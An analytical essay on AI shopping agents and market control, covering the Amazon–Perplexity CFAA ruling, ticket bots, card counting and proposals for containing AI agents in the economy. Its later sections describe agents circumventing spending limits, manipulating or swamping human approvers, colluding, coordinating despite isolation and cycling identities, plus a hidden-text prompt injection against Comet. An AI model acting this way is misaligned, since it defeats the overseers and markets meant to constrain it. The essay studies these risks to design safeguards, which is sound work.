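In an earlier case, *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court had treated accessing a computer as entering it. The three appeal judges concluded that Perplexity's servers had never entered Amazon's computers, because those servers exchanged messages only with the user's computer. Amazon argued that Perplexity had entered by using the Assistant, but the judges held that the user had entered, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the law applies to people and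 companies, and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies to this lawsuit because the same wording defines both the crime and the grounds for suing. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, its users might have committed a crime by helping it.

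The decision makes a developer's liability depend on whether its own systems contact the website, which most shoppers would never notice. If two agents follow the same instructions to buy the same pushchair, one in a browser on the user's laptop and the other on its developer's server, only the second agent's developer contacts Amazon directly, so it runs a greater legal risk. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. The ruling thus gives developers an incentive to run agents on the user's computer, where websites find them harder to detect.

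The judges also thought Amazon had shown little harm. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that they found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing and its other evidence weak, including a claim that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes them as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

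Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review and that their ruling would dominate an area of law with few precedents (Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026)). The court refused on September 10.

### Amazon can still block agents

Amazon doesn't need a statute to refuse to serve a visitor, although *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) concludes that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The court did not order Amazon to admit Perplexity's agent, Comet, and Amazon blocked another agent ten days after losing its last request.

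Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that users who sent Muse to Amazon began seeing a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's terms. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

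The right to sue matters most when blocking fails. If Amazon can recognise an agent, it can block the agent within seconds without suing. If it can't, as with Comet, it needs a court to make the developer stop. The ruling would therefore matter less if detection improved and more if agents behaved more like people.

Amazon can also rely on contracts. The judges said in a footnote that their decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service, which its customers have accepted. Such terms can be effective. In a case between LinkedIn and a company called hiQ, the Ninth Circuit decided in 2022 that copying public web pages was not unauthorised access. But Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ was later found to have broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

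Contract claims are less useful in the Comet case, because the people who accepted Amazon's terms and then used an agent are Amazon's own customers. Amazon has little to gain from suing them. It could close their accounts, but it would lose their purchases. It could also try other claims against Perplexity, such as a claim that Perplexity interfered with the customers' contracts.

The case has returned to the lower court. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighs a user's permission, so a developer whose servers do contact Amazon might still lose under *Power Ventures*. The court also left room to rule differently on agents that act with more autonomy.

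The facts are also in dispute. The judges took much of their technical account from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and other supporters of Perplexity, although they found it consistent with both companies' descriptions. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin reports that in it Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's, the main reason for the August ruling would no longer apply.

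### New Jersey's card counters

Casinos in New Jersey have had less freedom than Amazon to exclude customers. In blackjack, the player's chances improve when many high cards remain in the deck, so a card counter tracks the cards and bets more at those moments. Suppose the casino has an edge of 0.5% on 80 hands, and the player has an edge of 1% on another 20. Someone who bets $10 on every hand loses $2 on average. A counter who bets $10 on each of the 80 hands and $200 on each of the 20 wins $36 on average. The casino loses to the counter for the same reason a bookmaker loses to a skilled sports bettor, which is that the customer bets most when the odds are in the customer's favor.

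In January 1979 the casino Resorts International barred Ken Uston, a well-known card counter, from its blackjack tables. Uston challenged the ban, and the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled against the casino in *Uston v. Resorts International* (1982). State law gave the Casino Control Commission exclusive power to set the rules of casino games, and the commission had no rule against counting, so a casino could not impose its own. The court added that owners who open their property to the public have no right to exclude people unreasonably, and that Uston had not threatened anyone's safety or disrupted the casino.

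New Jersey's regulators still let casinos use more decks and shuffle early. Both make card counting less profitable, so the right to stay at the table did not guarantee a profit.

The ruling protected players who relied on their own skill, but it did not cover machines. New Jersey separately bans players from using an electronic device designed to give them an advantage, so a person may count cards mentally but not with a hidden computer. Casino staff can enforce that distinction because they can watch a player's hands, whereas an online bookmaker sees only the bet.

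The ruling has not become a general rule for gambling either. Casinos in Nevada can still ask card counters to leave, and even Massachusetts, which now requires bookmakers to explain their limits, lets them decide which customers to limit.

### Ticket bots

The federal Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 gives ticket sellers a legal protection that Amazon lacks. It bans getting around a technical measure that a seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or its rules on the order of buying. It also bans reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part or should have known. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states enforce it.

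The BOTS Act does not ban bots, despite its name. An agent can join the queue and buy two tickets for its owner without breaking any limit, while a person who types everything by hand may break the law by using false accounts to get past a technical control on how many tickets each customer can buy. Enforcement therefore doesn't require proof that software was involved, but someone still has to find out which accounts belong together.

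The FTC brought its first cases in 2021, against three ticket brokers, and became more active after President Trump ordered stricter enforcement in March 2025. In August 2025 it sued Key Investment Group, a broker in Maryland, alleging that the company had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy 379,776 tickets in a little over a year. For one Taylor Swift concert, it allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets. That averages 5.6 tickets per account, under the limit of six, so a check of each account's total might have found nothing wrong. The broker denied using bots.

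A month later, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation. They alleged that Ticketmaster knew brokers were exceeding its limits and let them continue because it earned money each time a ticket changed hands. According to the complaint, an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts, and an executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". Live Nation disputed the claims and argued that the Act was never meant to apply to ticket sellers.

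A ticket seller might hesitate to enforce its own limit because it can earn more when brokers resell tickets. Suppose it charges a $20 fee on a $100 ticket. If a fan buys the ticket and attends, the seller earns $20. If a broker buys it and resells it on the same platform for $200, the seller also collects $20 from the broker and $30 from the new buyer, for a total of $70. The FTC says Ticketmaster collected $3.7 billion in resale fees between 2019 and 2024. In October 2025, after the suit, Ticketmaster told senators that it would stop brokers from holding multiple accounts, which suggests it could have done more to enforce the limits earlier.

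### Institutions look for what costs them money

Ticketmaster is an extreme case, if the allegations are true, but every institution that runs a detector also decides what it is worth detecting.

| Institution | How the participant affects its income | What it has most reason to detect | What it has less reason to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker | Loses money to skilled bettors | Customers who get good prices | Programs that lose |
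| Financial exchange | Earns fees from fast traders | Overload and manipulation | Fast traders who profit at others' expense |
| Retailer that sells advertising | Loses advertising views to shopping agents | Agents that buy for people | Agents it operates itself |
| Seller of advertising space | May earn money from fake views | Bots that its customers can identify | Bots that pass as people |
| Ticket seller with a resale business | Earns fees from brokers | Bots that overload the site | Brokers with many accounts |

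A retailer's incentive to exclude agents is less obvious than a bookmaker's, because an agent that buys something still brings in a sale. Suppose a retailer makes $3 from selling an item and another $2 from advertisements the customer sees before buying it. If an agent buys the item and ignores the advertisements, the retailer makes only $3. It loses $2 if the customer would have bought from it anyway, and gains $3 if the customer would otherwise have bought elsewhere. Agents therefore increase the retailer's profit only if more than 40% of their purchases would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

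A small shop with few visitors could easily pass that test. Amazon might not, since many people already start their shopping there. Its advertising business brought in about $56 billion in 2024, and Perplexity has argued that this business is the real reason for the lawsuit. In its appeal brief, Perplexity accused Amazon of wanting to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

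In statements to reporters, Amazon mostly objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, which Meta denies being able to see. It also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which help it sell more. A company can have both a sound security reason and a commercial one for the same decision, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more.

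A company's position on outside agents can be checked against how it runs its own. An Amazon spokesperson said that shopping agents should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, makes purchases from other companies' websites, and in early 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon said they could opt out, which is a weaker standard than asking permission first.

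Some operators exclude agents because other customers might otherwise leave, even if this reduces short-term income. The New York Racing Association restricted computer teams whose bets earned it money, and Chess.com closes cheats' accounts. In both cases, the customers who suffer can see that they are losing and can go elsewhere. An advertiser that pays for a fake view may never find out, so the seller has less incentive to block fake views.

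### Consumer choice against the site's interests

The argument for letting agents in is strongest when they help people compare shops. A person who asks for the cheapest suitable pushchair doesn't want to see the one whose maker paid for the top position. If the largest retailer can admit its own agent and exclude all others, developers will find it hard to offer an independent one. The EFF sees the lawsuit as part of a pattern of large companies using the anti-hacking law to intimidate smaller ones that build tools for users. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, which could affect journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study websites.

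Security is the best argument on the other side. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that hidden text on a web page could make Comet reveal private information from a user's other accounts. The user agreed to risk their own account, but the retailer may have to deal with any fraudulent order and refund. This is a good reason to require safeguards, though it would apply equally to a retailer's own agent.

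The cost per sale of serving machines depends on how often they buy. If every shopper's agent compared 50 shops and opened ten pages at each before buying, a typical shop would serve about 500 pages for every sale. At a hypothetical cost of 0.05 cents a page, a shop would spend 25 cents per sale, which it could afford if it made $3 on each one. A free reference site would have the same costs but no sales revenue to cover them.

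Fairness matters most when supply is fixed. An agent that buys 200 concert tickets leaves 200 fewer seats for other people at the original price, but other customers lose very little if it buys a pushchair that the shop can reorder. The BOTS Act is therefore easier to justify than a general ban on shopping agents would be. A skilled bettor's gain, by contrast, comes largely from the bookmaker, which chose the price.

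Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's article, sees danger both in letting websites enforce their own bans on agents and in denying them that power. If every website could enforce a ban, people might risk a lawsuit whenever they failed to check a site's terms. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors. Goldman expects websites to claim more power than they need.

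Developers have little reason to declare their agents while sites like Amazon block the ones they recognise. Payment might change this. In the earlier example, a $2 fee per purchase would make up for the retailer's lost advertising revenue, so it would have no financial reason to turn the agent away. In *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) considers how money will change hands to be one of the unsettled questions.

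## What does this imply for containing capable AI agents in the economy?

A bookmaker often knows less about a match than the customer it limits, and a broker can cap a trading program's position without knowing what the program is trying to do. This suggests a hopeful argument about AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for their owners:

1. Institutions already limit participants who are better than they are at betting, trading or bidding.
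2. They can do so without understanding the participants' strategies.
3. AI agents that act in the economy have to go through similar institutions.
4. Similar limits could therefore bound the harm that AI agents do, even if nobody understands their plans.

A $5 limit on each bet applies equally to an expert, a program and a lucky amateur, so the argument doesn't depend on detecting agents or making them well behaved.

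### Better at what?

Institutions limit participants who outperform them, but those participants are usually better at only one thing. A skilled bettor finds mispriced bets more reliably than the bookmaker does, but the bookmaker still controls the system that accepts or refuses each bet, and knowing about football odds doesn't help the bettor change it.

A general-purpose AI agent might be good at both writing software and persuading people. It could look for a flaw in the program that enforces its spending limit, or ask an employee to raise the limit. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) warns that a highly capable system might manipulate the people who approve its actions, or send them more requests than they can check. Betting provides little evidence about this, because customers who want to get around a limit usually borrow someone else's account rather than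 attack the bookmaker's systems.

A limit is therefore more reliable if the agent can't reach the system that enforces it. *Prediction Arena* (2026), for example, let AI models trade on real prediction markets. Each model had a separate $10,000 account and a short list of approved tools, and an intermediate program checked its orders. The model could not borrow, move money to another account or put more than 15% of its account into one market.

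The 15% limit slows losses but doesn't cap them. A model that put 15% of its remaining money into each of ten markets in turn, and lost all of it each time, would have about $1,970 left ($10,000 × 0.85¹⁰). The model can't lose more than $10,000, because the account is separate and the model can't borrow.

### Limits that ignore strategy

The most an agent can spend is its largest permitted purchase, multiplied by the number of purchases it can make per hour and the hours until somebody stops it. If a shopping agent can spend up to $200 at a time and make ten purchases an hour, and its owner checks on it after eight hours, it can waste at most $16,000. Halving any of the three numbers halves the maximum loss, regardless of why the agent is buying things.

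Several controls that institutions already use should work on AI agents in much the same way:

| Control | Existing example | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on size or rate | Stake factors, position limits | Bounds the loss before anyone reacts | Harm that doesn't depend on size |
| Delay | Speed bumps | Leaves time to cancel | Harm that builds up slowly |
| Complete records | India's tagged orders | Shows who did what | Activity split between venues |
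| Responsible owner | Registration of trading firms | Gives someone a reason to be careful | Owners with nothing to lose |
| Power to stop at once | Kill switches | Prevents further actions | Actions already completed |

Chan and colleagues add rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, and oversight layers, which monitor an agent and let someone step in when necessary. A company can use either without waiting for others to adopt it, whereas an agent's identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it. Oversight layers are limited by how much people can review. If an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and the layer flags 1% of them, checking each flag for two minutes would take about 33 hours of work each day. The company could have another AI system check the flags, but then it would have to trust that system.

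Stopping an agent also means stopping any work it has handed to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues point out that this requires tracking every delegated task.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outside enforcement can restrain agents without controlling their decisions. Pairs of language models ran competing firms and repeatedly chose how much of each of several products to sell. Such firms can earn more by dividing the market. Suppose two firms sell two products that cost nothing to make, and the price of each product in dollars is 12 minus the number of units on sale. If the firms compete normally, each sells 4 units of each product, both prices are $4, and each firm earns $32. If each firm instead takes one product for itself and sells 6 units, both prices rise to $6 and each firm earns $36.

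Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs. A written ban on collusion made no reliable difference. In a third version, a program examined public market outcomes and applied penalties from a published list when it found evidence of coordination. Severe collusion fell to 5 of 90 runs (5.6%).

This is good evidence that an institution can restrain agents without understanding them, at least in a small market. But the researchers knew in advance what collusion would look like, and neither firm could leave for another market. The penalties and the measure of collusion both relied on public outcomes, so the models may have learned only to avoid penalized outcomes. That might be enough for the buyers, since they care about prices rather than the models' intentions.

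An institution can judge harm from an agent's actions without working out its strategy, unless the harm depends on why the agent acted. In the Jane Street dispute, for example, someone has to work out the firm's strategy to tell whether it was hedging or manipulating an index.

### Harm that costs the venue nothing

Bookmakers notice skilled customers because those customers cost them money. A marketplace that earns a commission has no such warning when one customer's agent outwits another's.

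Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude models trade their belongings. Each person had a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated without consulting anyone. The company ran four versions of the market at once, but the employees exchanged goods in only one, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Opus 4.5.

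On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Yet people rated the deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in three.

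Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, so a marketplace charging a 10% commission would have earned over 50 cents more per sale when the buyer had the weaker agent. The participants were volunteers from one company, and the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere. But a cap on deal size would hardly affect an advantage of a few dollars per deal, and customers who don't notice a loss won't complain about it.

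Spending caps also do little to prevent a single irreversible act. An agent that publishes its owner's medical records or deletes a company's only backup may spend nothing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit a bond before they take on high-stakes tasks, and forfeit it if an overseer finds malice or negligence. Suppose a dangerous shortcut is worth $10,000 to an agent's owner, who keeps the gain whether or not the overseer notices. If the overseer catches half of such cases, the bond has to exceed $20,000 to make the shortcut unprofitable. Many small businesses couldn't afford that, and it wouldn't deter an owner who wanted to cause damage. Requiring a person's approval before each irreversible act is probably safer, but it is practical only if there are few such acts.

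### When every agent stays within its limit

Even if each agent is limited, a group of agents can do far more than any one of them is allowed to. For example, 1,200 agents that can each spend $500 a day can together spend $600,000 a day. Separate accounts or computers don't guarantee that agents will act separately, either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated and coordinated their work, even though the company had meant to isolate them from one another.

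Agents can also do harm together without communicating. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which five firms sold the same product for 365 days. A language model ran each firm, every unit cost the firm $1, and each consumer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, they undercut one another until prices fell below cost, and 13 of the 15 firms across three runs (87%) went bankrupt. The survivors then charged an average of 3.4 times the unit cost. The bankruptcy rate was 67% with GPT-5.4 and zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

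A cap on each firm's orders would not have prevented this, because firms cut prices all the time. Instructing firms to keep prices above cost reduced bankruptcies in many cases. But when consumers could compare all five firms, more than 65% of firms still failed, even when every firm had the instruction.

The instruction also conflicts with efforts to prevent collusion. In markets that stayed stable, prices were between 1.45 and 2.69 times the unit cost. A regulator would need to know the firms' other costs to tell whether those prices were sustainable or inflated.

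In a second simulation, a dishonest agent controlled several of 12 used-car sellers and replaced any identity whose reputation fell too low. With nine identities, it got only 10–17% of the revenue because buyers avoided most of its cars. But buyers also bid less often, about six times per round compared with ten when the agent had three identities. Some of the harm was therefore purchases that didn't happen, which would be hard to find in transaction records. Limiting each person to one account would have prevented the agent from replacing its identities.

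Market manipulation can also involve several agents. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) concludes that overseers need to judge each request and also connect agents' messages, their requests and market conditions over time.

### Do rules made for people suit agents?

*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) points out that theories of economic institutions rest on a single observed case, humans, who can't copy themselves. Banning one copy of an agent removes very little skill from the market if its owner can start another, unlike banning an experienced human trader.

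Even without copying, markets of agents can behave differently from markets of people. In a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers, human traders usually settle near the price at which supply equals demand. Language models did so less reliably in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026).

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied markets like car repair, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. One-off dealings between GPT-5.1 agents often broke down because sellers set prices at which customers could expect to lose. Trade recovered when the agents dealt with each other repeatedly, but one seller then tended to attract most of the customers.

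*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulation built at Microsoft. AI assistants acting for customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for an order. One market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, another had 100 and 300, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. A purchase was worth twice its usual price to the customer if it met all of their requirements, and nothing otherwise. For example, a customer who wanted outdoor seating and a meal that usually costs $20 would gain $22 by paying $18 at a restaurant that offered both, but would lose the $18 if the restaurant had no outdoor seating.

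When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search tool, more choice led to worse results. Going from 3 search results to 100 in the larger restaurant market reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Dishonest advertising by businesses often worked on the weaker models but hardly ever on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

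The assistants also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. A business would therefore gain more from replying quickly than from cutting its price, and might spend money on speed as trading firms do. The remedy that economists proposed for stock exchanges could work here too. A marketplace could collect offers for a minute and then show them all at once in random order. This might remove most of the advantage of replying first, because a business's position in a list had little effect on the stronger models' choices. Newer models may be more likely to wait and compare offers, but in that case the rule would only add a minute's delay.

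### A separate economy for agents

Another option is to let agents trade in markets of their own, so that a failure there doesn't spread. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify agent economies by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by their permeability, the extent to which events inside an agent economy affect the rest of the economy and vice versa. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless someone intervenes. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices that many researchers attribute partly to trading algorithms.

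One possible barrier is a special currency for agents. If a company converts $10,000 into this currency and the agents' market collapses, it loses at most $10,000, provided nobody has made loans or promises that depend on the same money. But Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless, because an agent that can't pay a real airline can't book a flight.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues turn this idea into a more detailed plan. They worry that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear in a network of specialised agents. Tests of each agent would then miss what the network could do. The plan has four layers: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Much of the market layer resembles financial regulation. It includes automatic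 halts when activity surges, tamper-proof records, and a verified legal owner for every agent, including agents that other agents create.

Several layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four layers misses one harmful action in ten. If their failures are independent, one harmful action in 10,000 gets past all four. But if one in 100 exploits a weakness that all four share, perhaps because they all rely on the same AI model, about one in 100 gets through.

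Competition could also weaken the plan. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so a competitor that skips them can undercut it. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents could charge a higher price. Customers would have good reason to pay it if an agent without these checks might lose their own money, but less reason if the damage would fall on strangers.

Nobody has tested the proposed plan as a whole. The anti-collusion experiment supports one part, enforcement based on public outcomes, in markets with two firms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature than other agent infrastructure.

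### Moving to a more welcoming venue

AI agents may have to go through institutions, but their owners can often choose which ones. A bookmaker that limits a skilled customer protects itself even if the customer goes to a competitor, but limits meant to protect the public are less useful if the agent can do the same harm elsewhere.

Suppose agents would bring ten exchanges a total of $10 million a year in fees. If nine exchanges exclude them, the tenth could collect the full amount, so each exchange has a reason to admit them. This is why Tomašev and colleagues describe permeability as a collective action problem. It results from many people's choices, and no one person controls it. A law that covers every exchange in a jurisdiction, like the European Union's rules on trading algorithms, can solve the problem there.

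Betting exchanges and prediction markets already accept many of the skilled bettors that bookmakers limit, but there is little evidence about how many move. When the New York Racing Association restricted computer teams, their betting at its tracks fell by nearly half, but that figure doesn't show how much of the money went to other tracks.

Agents banned from one venue may move to another, which can make the ban useless or even improve its effect, depending on where they go. If half of the banned agents stop trading and the other half move to a venue where each does twice as much harm, the total harm stays the same. If the agents instead move to a market of professionals who can protect themselves, the ban helps ordinary customers even though the agents are still trading.

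### The case for letting agents in

Excluding agents also has a cost for the people they would have served. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that agents could greatly reduce transaction costs, the time and money people spend on finding prices, negotiating, and checking that the other side keeps its promises. (One of the five economists works at Amazon, and the paper says that its views are not the company's.)

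Suppose a better phone contract would save someone $60 a year, but finding it would take three hours that the person values at $90. The search becomes worthwhile if an agent can do it for $1. Companies that profit from customers who don't shop around would then lose money, and some may want to exclude agents for that reason.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that users bring with them and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform supplies as a bowling alley supplies shoes. The platform's agent may work better on its own site because it can use more data and tools, but it may also steer customers towards products that are profitable for the platform. If the platform bans outside agents, customers can't easily check whether its own agent is steering them.

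Open access can cause congestion. If agents make applying for a job take almost no effort, employers may receive too many applications to read properly. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with charges or other limits. At $2 per application, someone who applies for ten jobs would pay $20, and someone whose agent applies for 5,000 would pay $10,000. Unlike a ban on agents, the fee doesn't require the platform to know whether a person or an agent filled in the form. However, even $20 may be a lot for someone without a job.

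A ban can also leave a site with a more dangerous mix of agents. Suppose 1,000 agents declare themselves to a shop, and fraudsters control 50 of them. The shop then bans agents, and 900 of the 950 honest ones leave. The other 50 stay but stop declaring themselves, and so do all 50 of the fraudsters' agents. The fraudsters' share has risen from 5% to 50%. If the shop then studies the agents it catches, it may conclude that half of all agents are dangerous and that the ban was justified.

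The separate channel that Chan and colleagues propose would keep more of the honest agents visible. In an emergency, such as a malicious program spreading between agents, a site could also close that channel while people continued to use the ordinary pages. But this would stop only the agents using the channel, so a site that drives agents into hiding in normal times will have less control over them in a crisis.
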